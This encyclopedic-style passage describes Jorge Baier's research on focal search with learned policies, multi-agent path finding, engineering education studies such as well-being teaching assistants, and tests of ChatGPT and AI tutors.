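A neural network trained to suggest the next move in a puzzle is called a policy. Always following its suggestions is risky, even if it is usually right. *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (Araneda, Greco and Baier, 2021) illustrates this with the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. If a policy is right 95% of the time and the shortest solution has 50 moves, the chance that it gets every move right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%.

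Their remedy uses focal search, a 1982 algorithm that can use any guide and still limit the cost of the solution. The user chooses a factor *w*. Setting it to 1.5, for example, limits the solution's cost to 1.5 times that of the best one. The search keeps its usual queue, ordered by *f*, which is computed with a heuristic that never overestimates. A second list, called FOCAL, contains the states in the queue whose *f* is at most *w* times the lowest *f* there. If *w* is 1.5 and the lowest *f* is 50, FOCAL contains every state in the queue with an *f* of up to 75. The learned guide is used only to choose which state in FOCAL to examine next, since the *f* values determine which states go into the list.

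A poor guide can make the search much slower, but it cannot push the solution's cost over the bound. Until the search ends, the queue contains at least one state on an optimal path. Because *h* never overestimates, that state's *f* is at most the optimal cost, and so is the lowest *f* in the queue. When the search picks the goal from FOCAL, *h* is zero, so *f* is the actual cost of the solution and is at most *w* times the optimum. The guarantee requires an ordinary heuristic that never overestimates alongside the network.

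Araneda and colleagues compared several ways of ordering FOCAL. The most successful was also one of the simplest: count the moves on the path that differ from the policy's first choice, and examine the path with the fewest such discrepancies. They justify this with a small calculation. If the policy is right with probability *a* and there are *m* other moves available, the probability that a path is the beginning of an optimal solution is

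*p* = *a*ⁱ · ((1 − *a*)/*m*)ʲ,

where *i* is the number of moves that agree with the policy and *j* the number that do not. With *a* = 0.9 and *m* = 3, each agreement multiplies the probability by 0.9 and each disagreement by only 0.033. Ten agreements in a row give 0.35, while nine agreements and one disagreement give 0.013. The disagreements matter so much more that the search can ignore the rest. The calculation assumes that each state has only one best move and that the policy is equally reliable everywhere.

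To see how accurate a policy has to be, they tested artificial policies with accuracies from 70% to 100% on three small problems: the 8-puzzle, sorting nine pancakes by flipping part of the stack, and a blocks-world task with eight blocks. They compared the results with weighted A\*, a standard algorithm that offers the same kind of cost limit by multiplying *h* by *w*. In general, the policy was worth using if it was at least about 80% accurate. In the blocks world, 70% was enough, probably because the ordinary heuristic was weak there. With *w* close to 1, weighted A\* was faster, because both algorithms then have to examine about the same number of states and focal search has to maintain two lists.

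They also trained a real network for the 15-puzzle on about 1.5 million examples, and it chose a best move in 87.5% of test cases. On a standard set of 100 puzzles with *w* = 2, search using the discrepancy count examined about a tenth as many states as weighted A\* but was only roughly three times faster. Each step took about ten times as long with the network. Matías Greco, Jorge Toro, Hernández and Baier returned to the problem of slow heuristics in "K-Focal Search for Slow Learned Heuristics", a 2024 article in *IEEE Access*.

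The trained network also violated the assumption that errors are spread evenly. It solved the first ten puzzles in the set optimally but did poorly on harder ones. The artificial policies could not be used to test this assumption, and they were possible only because the three small problems fit entirely in a computer's memory. Puzzles also have exact rules and a known goal, so these results provide little evidence about tasks where the problem description may be wrong.

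### Several agents, and goals over time

From 2019 Baier also worked on multi-agent path finding, in which several robots must reach their destinations without colliding. His approach, which resembles the reformulation in his thesis, is to translate the problem into logic and run an existing solver on it. dblp lists a 2020 conference paper with Rodrigo Gómez and Hernández that uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and a 2022 article with Asín, Rodrigo López and Sebastián Hagedorn on a new Boolean encoding. Husár, Švancara and Barták (2025) write in *On Path Selection for Reduction-Based Solving of Multi-Agent Pathfinding Using Graph Pruning* that this kind of method is strongest on smaller maps, even when the agents often get in each other's way. Ordinary search is better on large maps with few conflicts.

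*A Theoretical Bound Which Improves the Performance of Compilation-Based Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Lopez, Asin-Acha and Baier, 2025) is the most recent of these papers. (Baier's faculty page at Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile lists it without a title, as *IEEE Access* 13, pages 86133–86143.) A logical encoding covers a fixed number of time steps. To guarantee the cheapest solution, the final run must allow enough steps for it, but too many make the encoding larger than necessary. Lopez and colleagues proved a new upper limit on the number of steps needed, which was 21.2% lower on average than the previous one and made the encodings about a third smaller. Their program, ReBo, computes this limit by splitting the problem into parts and solving each part optimally. This takes extra time, but ReBo still solved 4.9% more problems than a leading solver.

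The gain is fairly modest. ReBo uses a rule of thumb to choose how to split the problem, so it cannot guarantee an optimal solution, although it never missed one in tests on 2,890 warehouse and random problems. Benchmarks like these are also weak evidence of how physical robots would perform. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*, point out that tests in this field usually rely on simplified robot models, which leaves a large gap between benchmark results and practical performance.

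Baier's 2022 paper with Jaime Middleton and Rodrigo Toro Icarte combines two subjects he had worked on before, real-time search and goals expressed in linear temporal logic (LTL) over finite sequences. A fuller version of Escuela de Ingeniería UC's publication list includes the 2025 article on multi-agent path finding but no papers from 2026.

### Students

ANID's profile lists Nicolás Rivera, León Illanes, Jorge Torres and Rodrigo Toro Icarte as master's students who graduated under Baier's supervision. It also lists Pamela Calvo, whose undergraduate thesis he supervised, and master's student Dietrich Daroch and doctoral student Juan Sebastián Navarro, who were still working with him when the entry was last edited. The list is probably incomplete. For example, it omits Araneda and Greco, who wrote papers with Baier but may not have been his students.

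Several of the named students published in his main lines of research. Torres co-wrote the 2015 translation of LTL goals, and Calvo co-wrote a 2016 paper on planning with assumptions and sensing. Rivera and Illanes worked with Baier and Hernández on a different way to escape dead ends, in which the agent reconnects with a tree of ideal paths instead of learning new estimates. ANID lists a best student paper award from the 2013 Symposium on Combinatorial Search. The award must be for this work, since dblp lists no other paper by Baier at that meeting.

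Rivera has remained a regular co-author, and ANID lists him as a researcher at the Universidad de Valparaíso's institute of mathematical engineering. Toro Icarte was at CENIA by 2022. ANID's profile doesn't list later positions for the other students.

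## Studies of teaching and public statements on AI

Baier has published on engineering education since at least 2018, mostly with Isabel Hilliger, Gabriel Astudillo and other staff of the education office he has directed. Escuela de Ingeniería UC's list of the office's publications includes work on an entrepreneurship course for all engineering students and on FAIS, a system for learning students' names and faces in very large classes. Most of this research took place at his school, and the people evaluating a programme often also ran it.

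### Workload during the pandemic

In *Lacking time* (2023), Hilliger, Baier and Astudillo studied how COVID-19 affected the perceived workload of students and instructors in 22 engineering majors in 2020. They combined two surveys of instructors (110 responses), two surveys of students (2,218 responses), surveys measuring workload (3,131 responses) and two focus groups with a total of 18 students.

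Instructors and students both felt overloaded from the start of the pandemic. Over the first year, instructors became better at adapting activities and assignments to students' circumstances. Students still reported overload, especially those with a poor internet connection or frequent computer trouble.

The study has large student samples, and its focus groups add detail that surveys miss. But it covers only one university, where everyone went through the pandemic at the same time and engineering courses were already packed before it. The study is therefore good evidence that students felt overloaded, but much weaker evidence of how much of the overload came from online teaching.

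### Well-being assistants in large courses

During the pandemic the School also began to contact struggling students instead of waiting for them to ask for help. Piña, Hilliger and colleagues (2021), in *A Protocol to Follow-up with Students in Large-enrollment Courses*, describe the first trial, in an Advanced Programming course with 578 students in the second term of 2020. Baier was one of the co-authors. The "well-being teaching assistant" is a member of the course's teaching staff who follows a fixed procedure:

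1. After the first two assessments, a program uses students' grades to predict who is likely to fail. Students agree to this monitoring at the start of the course.
2. The assistant emails each of these students to ask how they are feeling about the course. The message doesn't mention the prediction.
3. The assistant works out the cause from the reply and offers help. A student who looks after a child may get a later deadline, and one who doesn't understand the material gets extra academic help. Students with mental health problems get a referral to the School's psychologists.

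Students who don't hand in an assessment get the same email. The first version of the program used naive Bayes and a later one used a support vector machine, both standard methods for learning to classify from past examples. Neither team reports how often the predictions were right, so it's unclear how many struggling students the program misses.

In the trial, 228 students answered a survey. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend such an assistant, 168 of 196 chose a number above 7. Six of the seven students in the group interviews named a benefit, most often the feeling that someone was there for them. One said of the assistant that "the simple fact of him trying was a really huge relief". However, the students chose whether to take part, and those who liked the assistant may have been more willing to answer.

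In *The Well-being Teaching Assistant* (2023), Baier, Hilliger and colleagues followed the programme as it spread to 27 courses in 2022. Assistants now had four training sessions, including some on mental health, and could consult a psychologist in the education office. The survey covered 202 students in three of the courses. Only 66 had been in touch with an assistant, and 55 of those wanted assistants in other engineering courses.

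The 2023 paper also has the only figures that connect the assistants to course results. In eleven courses, Baier and colleagues compared the number of contacts per student with the share of students who failed. Courses with more contact had slightly fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.25, but *p* was 0.44, so a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 44% of the time if the two were unrelated. One course has 25 registered students and a fail rate of 2.56%, although a single failure would be 4%, so the rates must come from a larger group of students. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a difficult course gives the assistant more students to contact, while a lecturer who never mentions the assistant reduces contact.

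Baier, Astudillo and colleagues (2025) turned to which courses need an assistant, in a paper marked *WIP* (the conference's label for work in progress). They used data from 64 courses in the second semester of 2024, including a survey of 468 students, focus groups with five assistants, and the assistants' records of their cases. The author note still describes Baier as associate professor and "Associate Dean for Engineering Education", apparently the English title of his directorship.

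According to the records, most of the work was fairly ordinary. Nearly half of the roughly 570 cases needed or received no further action, about a quarter led to more flexible deadlines or similar changes, and 19% led to personal academic help. Assistants marked 8% of cases as involving mental health. The number of cases per course ranged from one to 63, and course size did not explain the difference.

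In the focus groups, assistants said that rigid courses created more work for them and left them less to offer. If a lecturer refuses to move a deadline, for example, the assistant can only listen. The survey fits this account. Students who thought their lecturers were involved in the programme also reported more emotional support, and those who felt supported were much more likely to think the contact had solved their problem. But these answers came from the same questionnaire, so a student who was happy with the outcome may have rated everything else more highly. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include the lecturers' point of view.

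The programme's rate of growth is also unclear. The 2023 paper reports 27 courses for 2022, but the 2025 paper reports 43 for the same year and 163 for 2024, more than twice the 64 in that year's second semester. Svec, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *WIP*, report 52 for 2023. Some of the counts may include several sections of one course, but the papers don't explain the difference.

The 2021, 2023 and 2025 studies are good evidence that many students like the assistants and feel supported by them. They don't establish that the assistants reduce failures or improve mental health, because none of them compares students who had an assistant with similar students who did not. Since the programme spread gradually, the School could compare results in the same course before and after an assistant arrived.

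Escuela de Ingeniería UC lists a 2020 study by Mar Pérez-Sanagustín, Baier and others that had a control group. In an engineering course where students watched online lectures before class, 133 students used a tool that gave them feedback on their online activity and 109 did not. Those who used the tool were more engaged and planned their work more accurately, but the difference in academic achievement was not statistically significant. The study was observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

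### A planner that helps pupils work together

A video game for children combines Baier's planning research with his interest in teaching. Rojas, Sáez and colleagues (2022) built the game, described in *Using Automated Planning to Provide Feedback during Collaborative Problem-Solving*, with tasks that pupils can only solve together. An automated planner first works out a solution. The system then compares what the pupils do with the plan and gives them feedback meant to get them talking to each other.

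The solution is a partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two steps only when it matters. Suppose one child has to fetch a key and another has to move a crate before they can open a gate together. The plan requires both steps before the children open the gate, but either child can go first. With a single fixed order, one of these valid sequences would count as a mistake.

This freedom makes monitoring harder. For example, two independent chains of five steps each can be combined in 252 orders. Rojas and colleagues designed a monitoring method for plans with such chains that needs less computing power than earlier methods, which makes it useful in classrooms with ordinary computers. It presumably saves computation by tracking progress along each chain instead of considering every combined order.

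They tried the system with 42 pupils aged 10 to 13 and concluded that the feedback helped the pupils play better, communicate better and develop their skills in solving problems together. In the doctoral thesis *Development and assessment of collaborative problem-solving skills through technology*, the first author, Rojas Miranda (2022), claims more cautiously that the feedback lets these skills become visible during the game. This weaker claim is safer because the sample is small, and children who play together influence each other's results, so there are fewer than 42 independent cases.

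### ChatGPT and the engineering exam

In *WIP*, Balart, Baier and Castillo (2024) gave ChatGPT the School's Fundamental Competencies Exam, which students must pass to get their bachelor's degree in engineering. The exam has 110 questions on mathematics, natural sciences, and subjects such as economics, programming and ethics, and the pass mark is 60%. They used exams from 2020 to 2023 and entered each question once, converting formulas to a text format.

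| Model | Average score | Exams with at least 60% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.38% | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-4, text only | 63.06% | 6 of 7 |
| GPT-4, with images | 64.38% | 7 of 7 |

GPT-4 therefore passed narrowly. Its lowest score with images was 60.17%. ChatGPT did not have the reference handbook that students have during the exam, but the team excluded 23 questions, mostly because converting the files had made their matrices ambiguous. The team had not yet compared the scores with those of real students.

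These results are for old models. In *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), ChatGPT passed a whole engineering course on its own, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4, the model used in the exam test.

Balart and colleagues thought it very unlikely that ChatGPT had the competencies the exam is supposed to certify. Their main evidence was its performance in the blocks world, the kind of block-stacking problem Baier uses to explain planning. In a 2023 study by Karthik Valmeekam and others, people solved more than 70% of a set of these problems, while versions of ChatGPT solved no more than 6%. Balart and colleagues argued that a system that fails at stacking blocks probably can't model a physical situation with differential equations either, a competency the exam is supposed to test. If ChatGPT can pass the exam without that competency, perhaps students can too.

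The first part of this argument is dated because it depends on the poor reasoning of 2023 models. The inference from one kind of problem to another was also weak, since a model could be bad at planning and still good at setting up equations. The conclusion about students is weaker still. An exam can be a reasonable test of people even if a machine passes it in some other way, just as multiplying large numbers on paper tests a person's skill even though a calculator can produce the same answers. To find out whether the exam works for students, the School would have to compare their scores with their performance on realistic engineering tasks. Balart and colleagues say only that the exam may be inadequate.

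### Judging AI tutors

A year later Baier worked on a program that judges the replies of AI tutors. It was entered in a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya et al., 2025) describes five tracks, including some that assess whether a tutor recognises a student's mistake, locates it precisely and gives useful guidance. The data come from chats about primary-school mathematics in which the student has made a mistake or is confused.

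*IALab UC at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Correa Busquets, Córdova Véliz and Baier, 2025) describes a program entered in the guidance track. The program had to decide whether a tutor's reply gave guidance, answering "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

They started from the theory of feedback, mainly the work of the education researcher Susan Brookhart. In this theory, a hint's usefulness depends on how it fits with the rest of the reply. For example, a hint in the right direction can still confuse a student into undoing correct steps if the tutor doesn't say which steps were correct. The team had the language model Claude draw up a checklist from three books and a journal article on teaching and assessment, then edited it by hand and turned it into 17 yes-or-no questions. One is whether the tutor says that some steps were correct, and another is whether the explanation of the mistake is accurate.

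The program first uses LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, to read the conversation and answer each question with 1 or 0. A random forest then turns the answers into a verdict. The forest consists of 500 decision trees, each trained on a slightly different sample of the data, and has learned from labelled examples which combinations of answers usually count as guidance. Suppose a pupil has added two numbers instead of multiplying them, and the tutor replies, "You picked the right numbers. What does 'three times as many' mean?" LearnLM might answer 1 to the questions about correct steps and about asking instead of telling, and 0 to the one about explaining the mistake.

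The best version used only 12 of the 17 questions. It kept the one about whether the tutor offers a strategy or hint, but dropped the one about whether the hint is correct. Correct hints may still matter, since LearnLM's answers to that question may have been unreliable or may have added nothing to the other answers.

The entry ranked eighth in its track, with a macro F1 of 0.537. To calculate F1 for one label, such as "yes", take the share of the program's "yes" verdicts that are right (precision, *P*) and the share of true "yes" cases that it finds (recall, *R*):

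F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 60% of replies deserved a "yes", a program that always answered "yes" would be right 60% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.75 for "yes" and 0 for the other two labels, for a macro F1 of 0.25.

The program's score of 0.537 is well above that, but still too low to rely on for individual replies. It chose the right label in 62.4% of cases, or 78.2% if "yes" and "to some extent" count as the same label, so about two fifths of its errors were confusions between full and partial guidance. Correa Busquets and colleagues also found the labels hard to apply without some teaching expertise, and some of the conversations had missing problems or mixed-up speakers.

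They see the result as some evidence for using separate features from teaching theory, because a developer can use the features to see what is wrong with a weak tutor. That is plausible, but they did not test whether developers could improve a tutor this way. They also give no score for LearnLM when it chooses the label directly, so it's hard to know how much the theory added.

Correa Busquets and colleagues most strongly criticize the task itself, because it evaluates a tutor on a single conversation. In the theory they use, good guidance depends on what the student already knows, which strategies have worked for them before and what they are supposed to be learning. A hint that helps a pupil who has forgotten one step could be useless to one who has never understood multiplication. But the data contain neither a student profile nor the aim of the lesson. They want tutors that know the learning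 objectives and build a profile of each student over time, and they think evaluations should take such profiles into account. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, since researchers would have to follow the same students over many sessions.

### Published views on AI

In these papers, Baier gives his views on AI jointly with his co-authors, mostly on how to use it well in teaching. The workload of the well-being assistants in the 2023 paper made it difficult to extend the programme to more courses, so he and his colleagues wanted to automate some of the work "without sacrificing the human connection".

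In the exam paper, presented at an American engineering education conference in June 2024, Balart, Baier and Castillo expected future engineers to use more advanced AI as students and at work. They called for changes to what engineering schools teach and how they test it. They also planned to study personalised learning with AI, as well as fairness, access and misuse in education.

Correa Busquets, Córdova Véliz and Baier make their firmest statement in the 2025 paper on tutors. They expect AI tutors to play a growing role in education, but want rigorous evaluation first. Skipping it, they write, would be "as unthinkable as hiring untrained teachers". None of the three papers takes a position on government regulation of AI, research policy in Chile or the risks of AI outside education.
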